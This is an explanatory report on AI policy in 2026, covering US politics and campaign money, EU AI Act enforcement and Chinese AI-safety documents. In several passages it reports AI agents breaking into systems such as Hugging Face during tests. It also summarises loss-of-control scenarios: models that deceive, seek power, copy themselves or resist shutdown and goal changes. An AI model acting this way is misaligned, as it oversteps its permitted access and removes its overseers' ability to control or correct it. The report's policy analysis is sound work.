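On 15 September FLI held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The speakers included Coxon, union leaders, actors, a Catholic archbishop, Senator Marsha Blackburn and Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act. Several came to discuss concerns other than extinction. Curi (2026) interviewed two of them beforehand for *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, wanted politicians to treat safety as seriously as innovation, and cited an agreement with Microsoft to protect students' data as an example of progress. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, feared that Congress would offer parents a good law on children's online safety in exchange for a bad one on AI.

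Sanders and Bannon both called the owners of AI companies oligarchs and wanted the government to restrain them, but they disagreed about China. According to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026), Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted the United States to "quarantine" its entire AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party immediately, cutting off chips and all other American technology, and to regulate AI at home afterwards.

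These remedies come from different beliefs about the threat. If the danger is a machine that nobody can control, it hardly matters which country builds it. An American pause would then protect Americans only if China paused too, so Sanders needs China's agreement. For Bannon, much of the danger is that a hostile government will benefit from American technology, so he is unlikely to trust that government's promises.

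Both plans have gaps. A quarantine might slow China's developers but would not stop them, and, like the existing chip controls, it would make China less willing to accept the inspections that a treaty needs. A treaty without reliable inspections would restrain only the side that kept to it. The United States could use a quarantine to press for a treaty, but Bannon would have to want the treaty. The alliance can therefore oppose the AI companies together, but it lacks the common foreign policy that a ban on superintelligence needs.

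### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders had already used safety arguments for another purpose, a moratorium on building new AI data centres, which he proposed in March 2026. The draft bill (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes both FLI's 2023 letter and its statement on superintelligence as reasons for the moratorium.

On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill on superintelligence itself, and they introduced it later that month. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. These are its main provisions, according to Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*:

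- Nobody may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. The term covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.
- Developers must pause work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models.
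- The United States must seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

MeriTalk reports that the new regulator would be a cabinet-level department. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. It makes sense to forbid the steps that lead to superintelligence, because a ban that took effect only after somebody had built one would come too late. The Declaration's clause against systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown is based on the same idea.

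The first definition is the bill's weakest part. FLI's 2025 preamble described superintelligence as AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar would ban a system that merely matched human performance on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and their summary does not specify whether that means the performance of an average person or an expert. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which company president Greg Brockman said might already qualify as artificial general intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* titled its critique of the bill *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The second definition is closer to what safety researchers fear, but nobody knows how to test whether a system could overthrow a government.

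Under this bill, the pause would stay in force if the regulator were slow or understaffed, whereas OpenAI's plan for federal testing would let a developer go ahead if the evaluators were late. The companies would therefore have a strong interest in seeing the regulator properly funded, as would Congress if it wanted American AI development to resume. But a president or party that disliked AI could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving the department unfinished.

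Other members of Congress preferred a much milder bill. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would direct federal standards officials to publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams points out that companies could ignore the guidelines.

Sanders and Casar also had critics on the left. In *The American Prospect*, a progressive magazine, Wimbish and Dayen blamed Coxon's warning for a "mass panic", which they considered the worst setting for making policy. They asked why Congress didn't just use existing laws. They also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were spending money quickly, might want a slowdown for financial reasons. Amodei had suggested letting the largest AI companies coordinate their pace, and there were signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards body. Wimbish and Dayen called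 this "cartelization".

Existing law covers some of what alarmed people that autumn. Breaking into computers is a crime, and California is suing OpenAI under a doctrine that predates computers. But criminal law usually requires that a person intended the harm, and perhaps no one intended what an AI agent did. Most lawsuits also come after the damage, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. The charge about cartels is harder to answer, because competition law exists to prevent rivals from agreeing to produce less, whatever their reason. The charge applies more to Amodei's proposal than to the bill, under which the government would order the pause and the companies would have no say in its terms.

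The bill has not become law. According to *Reason*, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, would be a priority for the next Congress. This ban would not require a definition of intelligence, and it concerns the danger that OpenAI emphasized most in its own policy plan. Legislators would still have to decide how much of a model's development AI can do before it counts as self-improvement. *Newsweek*'s *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reports that in early December Sanders was still calling in the Senate for a pause and a full ban.

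### Who paid for the AI campaigns

While the alliance argued about a ban, the AI industry was preparing for the midterm elections of 3 November, mostly through super PACs. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates' campaigns. By late September, AI companies, their executives and their investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related nonprofits, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

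Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It received $125 million from Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to federal filings examined in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). It passed $20 million to Think Big, an arm that supports Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, an arm that supports Republicans.

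Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It was founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors, and Amodei gave $1 million to one of its super PACs. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. But by Koltai's count of the filings, the nonprofit gave about $24 million to its three super PACs. The nonprofit may have complied with Anthropic's condition, but a large gift for other work frees money from other sources to be spent on elections.

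Two smaller groups attacked candidates instead of supporting them. The Guardrails Alliance draws on tech workers and teachers' unions, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) classes both as populist because they think the main problem is who controls AI. Her guide is the fullest account of the results, but her organisation, the Higher Ground Institute, is active in AI politics, so her figures need checking against other counts.

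Gage takes her totals from Transformer's tracker, which updates automatically from federal filings every six hours (Transformer, *About This Tracker*). On 6 November it showed that AI super PACs had spent $72.3 million, with $27.9 million on the industry's side and $44.4 million on the side that wants more regulation. Three days earlier, the journalist Molly White had counted $79 million across 68 seats, also from federal filings (White 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). The two totals are similar in scale, but they must count different committees, because the later one is lower.

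The side that wanted more regulation had therefore spent more on candidates, although Leading the Future had raised the most money. Much of Leading the Future's spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge, reports that the super PAC sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

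### What the advertisements said

These groups' advertisements often gave voters no sign that they had anything to do with AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while its Republican arm promoted one in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First likewise ran an advertisement friendly to Trump for a Texas Republican and one critical of him for a Texas Democrat. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI.

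*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run advertisements against tech companies or data centres. In South Carolina, the Democratic Senate candidate Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". The nickname was useful to Andrews because voters could see a data centre near their homes or its effect on their electricity bills. An argument about uncontrollable superintelligence would have been much harder to put into a short campaign message.

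### Results by party

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores was a candidate. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal filings, puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is still over two fifths of what the two networks spent on all the primaries.

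Bores lost to Micah Lasher even though he had nearly twice as much AI money. The contest was among Democrats, so the national swing between the parties can't explain the result. The loss doesn't show that voters rejected AI safety, because Lasher had campaigned on it too. Bores said afterwards that the spending had raised the issue's profile.

After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October they had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. The table gives the November results as Gage reports them.

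| Group | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported | Candidates it opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won in Florida; others won safe seats | Lost all three competitive races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; others won safe seats | – |
| Public First | Won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California | Lost in Alabama, Florida and two Texas districts; Senator Pete Ricketts won in Nebraska | – |
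| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | – | – | All 11 targets lost |

Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. He will represent San Francisco in the seat long held by Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed his bill.

Each side could find a victory in the results. Public First called the night a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Leading the Future, which still had just over $20 million, said it was looking ahead to 2028. But Altman had already conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and the results are poor evidence of what the money did.

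These results are hard to interpret because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won control of both chambers. Nearly every result in the table could have been predicted from the candidate's party alone. Public First supported candidates from both parties with similar messages about AI, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. Leading the Future, which wanted the opposite policy, had much the same results.

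The two populist groups' record looks the most impressive, but nine of their 10 targets were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The groups' lists add up to 11 because both counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. The national swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles, but a sitting congressman can lose for many reasons, so his race alone is weak evidence of the groups' influence.

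Super PACs also choose their races. White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how the cryptocurrency industry's committees, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, spread small sums among candidates who were certain to win, then advertised their success rate. Researchers would need to compare similar districts with and without AI money to measure its effect, and the committees did not distribute their money in a way that makes this easy.

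AI may also have contributed to the Democratic wave. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped Democrats win important races. In an NBC exit poll that Gage quotes, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question combined two subjects that a voter might feel very differently about. If AI politics did help produce the wave, subtracting the wave would remove some of the effect one wanted to measure.

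### The votes against data centres

On the same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The industry lost 40 of them and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large data centre companies that seek tax breaks.

Koebler (2026), in *‘There Is One Fight’*, saw the elections as a rejection of Silicon Valley's whole worldview. Safety advocates might see the results as support for their cause. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, quoted by Sledge, gave them a reason to when he said that the public disliked data centres and AI systems that might take their jobs "and maybe kill us all".

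Most of these voters, though, had more immediate reasons. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Those complaints would apply equally to a data centre that had nothing to do with AI, and people who think AI is useless could vote against one as readily as people who think it will end the world. The measures also reached the ballot mainly in places where people were already angry, so the 40 out of 41 result isn't representative of American opinion.

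A local ban also does little to prevent catastrophe, because the company can build in the next county and train an equally dangerous model there. A national moratorium like the one Sanders proposed in March could limit the computing power available for training. Local votes could help such a bill pass, even if some of its supporters don't fear superintelligence. But if companies then offered cheap electricity and clean water in return for permission to build, that would satisfy many of those supporters.

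### The statement against Anthropic

After the elections, part of the safety movement turned against Anthropic, which had paid for most of its side's campaign. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They also objected that in February it had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous.

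The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories, who ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, by the center's own count. Like the extinction statement three years earlier, this one was easy to sign for opposite reasons. A safety researcher could sign because she believed Anthropic was making a catastrophe more likely, and an accelerationist could sign because he resented a competitor that preached caution or wanted rules for everyone else while building the same technology.

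## The European Union: systemic risk in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over frontier models that the British and American testing agencies lack. The Commission can demand access to a model, test it, order its developer to reduce the risk and, if that fails, have the model withdrawn from the European market. It counts loss of control among the dangers these rules address. But the Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, was a product-safety law that hardly covered such models.

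### From products to models

The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would have had to test and document them before selling them, much as a lift manufacturer must show that its lifts meet safety standards. A model that can draft a contract, write code and answer medical questions has no single intended use, so it fitted none of the proposal's categories well.

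Safety groups wanted to close that gap, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had lobbied since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. Rights advocates and critical scholars, including AI Now, argued in 2023 that a model can acquire biases from its training data long before an employer uses it. Smaller European companies that built products on other firms' models worried that they might be held responsible for systems they could not inspect. All these groups wanted the Act to impose duties on the company that made the model.

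ChatGPT strengthened their case. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to regulate "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build applications. Technology companies resisted. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying, describes how American companies lobbied on the Act for years, with help from the US government late in the process. The group's *Byte by byte* (2023) adds that the companies had privileged access to senior policymakers in the last stage of negotiations. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

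### Three governments ask for a code of conduct

Some of the strongest resistance came from inside the EU. On 18 November 2023, when Parliament and the member states were close to a final deal, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing rules for foundation models in the Act itself. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish technical information about each model, including its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches.

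The three governments argued that the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Gavin Newsom made a similar argument the next year when he vetoed SB 1047. The argument is reasonable for discrimination in hiring, since a model can't harm an applicant until an employer uses it. It works badly for loss of control, because a model may do damage while its developer is still testing it, as Hugging Face found in 2026.

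France and Germany also had companies to protect. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were developing large models, and both lobbied their governments. Mistral's head of EU relations was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. Social Europe says that President Emmanuel Macron listened to him and that he played a key role in turning the French government against regulation. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that an Act that did not cover foundation models would be "a historic failure".

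The negotiators reached a deal that December after 36 hours of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models would have further duties concerning "systemic risk". The deal kept the three governments' idea of a code, but the code would explain the law instead of replacing it. A developer could follow this code of practice to show that it was meeting these duties.

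Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) called the result a major victory for the largest developers. In a joint statement before Parliament's final vote, the group and watchdogs in France and Germany complained that the Act "largely exempted" general-purpose AI (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). This fairly describes the rules for most models, which amount to paperwork, but understates the duties on frontier developers. In February 2024, two weeks before the vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which made it harder to argue that lighter rules had protected Europe's independence from American companies.

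### How the systemic-risk rules work

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. This impact may come from a model's wide reach or from its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread through the many products built on the model. EU law already used the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of very large online platforms, so officials were familiar with the term before they considered AI catastrophe. The definition can cover both a rogue model and mass discrimination. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but impose no duties, mentions failures of control and models that copy themselves.

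The rules apply in this order:

1. **Classification.** The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a smaller model that is just as capable.
2. **Notification.** The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.
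3. **Assessment and mitigation.** The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds.
4. **Reporting.** It must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
5. **Security.** It must protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack.

The AI Act exempts open models from some of the ordinary paperwork, but not from the duties on systemic risk. The American testing framework does not cover open models.

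The AI Office can request documents, examine a model and order changes. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the largest penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. But the Act doesn't require approval before release, so a developer that judges its own model safe can put it on the market and defend that judgement later.

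The Act also gives outside experts a formal role. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model by a simple majority vote, which may lead the Commission to put the model in the top class. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the panel's 60 members, who include Yoshua Bengio, Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, and legal scholars and ethicists. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has studied existential risk at Cambridge for more than a decade. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on recent losses of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. Haas thought that experts' influence lasts when they gain posts in government. The safety researchers on the panel hold posts created by statute, which a minister cannot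 abolish by renaming an institute.

### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but leaves the code of practice to specify how. Independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research group, helped lead the one on companies' internal governance.

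The first draft, from November 2024, included both loss of control and large-scale discrimination on its main list of systemic risks. By the third, in March 2025, loss of control was still on that list, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The drafters had moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a second list, which developers only had to consider. Rights groups protested that these risks had become optional.

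The final code is a partial retreat. Developers must assess the four main risks for every covered model and look for further systemic risks in each area the Act names, including fundamental rights, but have more freedom to conclude that there are none of these further risks. The code's description of loss of control is very close to the safety field's. It describes people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and gives deception, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals as possible sources.

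The Act provided a legal reason for treating the two concerns differently. It limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and even a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants. The rules on high-risk systems were meant to cover such discrimination. Rights groups could answer that a biased frontier model would spread its bias through thousands of products. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes this kind of spread.

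Companies and the US government wanted a weaker code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* accuses the Commission of favouring the developers while experts were drafting the code. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing it. The evidence of lobbying is good, but it doesn't show who moved discrimination to the second list. The safety researchers among the drafters may have had their own reasons for concentrating on catastrophe.

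Most of the leading developers signed the code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, which had once helped turn France against binding rules. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risk, and rejected those on transparency and copyright (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

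### Which beliefs survive in EU law

Lake's (2026) master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?*, offers one explanation of why some concerns become EU law while others fade. Lake applied the advocacy coalition framework to the Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper on AI, a discussion document that preceded the proposal. He could use 326 of the 440 position papers that organisations submitted. He wrote rules to pick out the sentences that expressed a belief about policy, about 9 per cent of the total, and sort them by theme. He then used k-means clustering, a standard method of grouping similar items, to divide the papers by the weight they gave each theme.

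This produced six clusters, which Lake treats as coalitions that share beliefs, not alliances that work together. Five each had a main theme: rights, the practical burden on industry, innovation, medical safety or technical governance. The sixth mixed several themes. The clusters matched types of organisation only loosely. NGOs wrote about 44 per cent of the papers in the rights cluster, and the largest cluster, on technical governance, included companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities.

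Lake scored the White Paper and the final Act in the same way and measured how closely each cluster's mix of themes matched each document. From the White Paper to the Act, the match weakened least for the technical governance cluster, which discussed standards, oversight and risk assessment. It weakened most for the industry and innovation clusters, and the rights cluster came in between. He attributes this to "institutional filtering". EU legislators have to specify who must do what and who will check compliance, so a belief already expressed as a workable duty is more likely to survive, whoever holds it.

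The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Any law contains more about duties and supervision than a discussion paper does, so part of the result may come from comparing two kinds of document. Lake did not study the negotiations and makes no claim about who influenced them. His method also cannot detect when a company got a clause removed, which is how much lobbying succeeds. A caption in the thesis contradicts the text about whether negative scores mean more or less similarity. This is probably a slip, but it concerns the main result.

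The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and none of the clusters was about frontier models, so the thesis cannot explain how catastrophic risk got into the Act. It does suggest the hypothesis that safety researchers may have persuaded EU policymakers partly because they had spent years developing measures that could be written into law as duties. Officials can check whether a company has counted its computing operations, run its tests and reported its incidents, but they could not enforce a law against "the risk of extinction".

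### The Digital Omnibus

Legislators later postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which complicates that hypothesis because those duties were just as detailed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the law's entry into force to 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

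The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems sold on their own, and from August 2028 to those used as safety components in products already covered by EU safety laws. The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies need were not ready (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). National governments were also behind. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about market surveillance, which they were due to do by August 2025.

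The Omnibus kept the systemic risk rules on schedule and enlarged the AI Office's role. The office alone now oversees most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and it can inspect companies on site. Legislators also banned systems that create child sexual abuse images or fake nude images of real people. The rules on frontier models, a late addition to the Act, are in force, but legislators delayed its original core, which protects people from harmful decisions about jobs or public services. Critics in Britain had feared that attention to catastrophe would distract from present harms. The European delay is consistent with that fear, but the stated reasons were costs and missing standards, and concern about extinction played no visible part.

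### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties under the Act. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission spent the first year in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which remain its first choice. Its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists both loss of control and threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks.

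By then it already had a case to consider, the break-in at Hugging Face. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July that the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for developers of models in the top class, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

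Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office was asking developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Such a question would not have made sense under the 2021 proposal.

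The AI Office has limited means to pursue the answers. It employs more than 140 people, including just over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

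On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Two days later no proceedings had begun, and the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main obstacle may be the Act's exemption for research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The break-ins happened during tests, and lawyers who spoke to the press in October doubted that the Act covered them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives that argument some support, because a developer must notify the Commission of a powerful model while still building it, and it would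 be odd to require notice if nobody had to manage the model's risks yet. But the exemption is clear enough that a court could side with the companies. If it did, the EU's detailed rules on loss of control would apply only once a model reached the market, while SB 53, a much weaker law, already makes developers assess the models they use internally.

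## China: one word for safety and security

Britain's change of name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute is hard to express in Chinese, because one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Translators into English have to pick one. In July 2024, the Communist Party announced a new system for supervising AI *anquan*. Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) translated the term as "AI security", while others wrote "AI safety". The full Chinese title of the national standard for chatbots uses *anquan* twice. The American translation, Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), renders it first as "cybersecurity" and then as "safety".

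Chinese has an unambiguous term for loss of control, *shikong*, so people can name the danger directly. But a danger to *anquan* belongs to a policy area that was established long before anyone worried about frontier models. Officials in that area protect political stability, control what people can read online and try to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology. Safety advocates in China therefore had little trouble getting AI accepted as an *anquan* problem. But an official told to make AI *anquan* can comply by making chatbots politically reliable. In the policy texts examined in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, *anquan* is most closely associated with "stability".

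### Who carried the argument

Senior scientists brought the catastrophic-risk argument into Chinese policy debates. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University signed the extinction statement of May 2023. That October, Zhang and two Tsinghua colleagues, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, met Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in England for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

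Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, connects these scientists with companies and with safety researchers abroad. In July 2025 it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. The laboratory is a state-backed research institute that also tests models for dangerous abilities.

Some of these people were already close to the leadership. Xue chaired a government committee of experts on AI governance, and Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) reports that by that summer, members of the Politburo had also acknowledged that AI could have disastrous effects on humanity. But nobody in China can campaign against government policy as the Future of Life Institute does in the United States, so the argument could influence policy only as far as an official body chose to adopt it.

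The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, went furthest in taking up AI safety arguments. Its standards committee, known as TC260, turns broad policy into technical requirements. The CAC is also China's main internet censor, and it already had a way of checking AI services before their release.

### What the documents say about loss of control

Xi announced the first of the main documents, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Under its list of good practices, developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but the document does not explain how anyone might lose control. China also uses the document to object to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply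 of AI technology.

The Third Plenum, a Party meeting in July 2024, produced a resolution with 300 reforms to complete by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. One clause is about AI *anquan*, in a passage that also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity. The resolution does not mention loss of control, but through it the Party's leadership instructed ministries to work on AI *anquan*.

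That September, TC260 supplied the missing scenario in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it wrote to carry out Xi's initiative, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the drafters could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. MIRI makes much the same argument, apart from the self-awareness.

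In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan to an international audience in Shanghai. The plan recommends testing, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies, but includes no loss-of-control scenario.

The second version of the framework, published two months later for China's annual cybersecurity week, was much more detailed. Its drafters added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of their principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also note new warnings that terrorists could learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. One proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data, which suits a regulator with long experience of filtering content. For loss of control, the drafters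 suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, which would help only if the model did not prevent people from using them.

Chinese experts noticed the change. Sheehan and Singer quote the law professor Hong Yanqing, who thought the framework had brought "existential risks" into policy. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang described the framework's aim as guarding national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Chinese policy uses the word *anquan* for all three, though a Western safety researcher would probably question the inclusion of social stability.

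The next document, a binding law, is much vaguer. In October 2025 the national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which took effect in January 2026. In it, the state promises to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring. The article gives developers no specific duty to prevent loss of control.

### From forecast to incident reports

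Chinese officials wrote more about loss of control in 2026 and began to treat it as a present problem. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. The Straits Times reports that developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the guidelines, "operational loss of control" is a security risk, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

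Xi took up the subject in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he listed four questions "posed by our times", beginning with how to get along with "thinking machines" (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) shows how he combined the different meanings of *anquan*. Under a single heading, he called for AI to stay under human control and for countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Chinese diplomats often make that complaint about American export controls.

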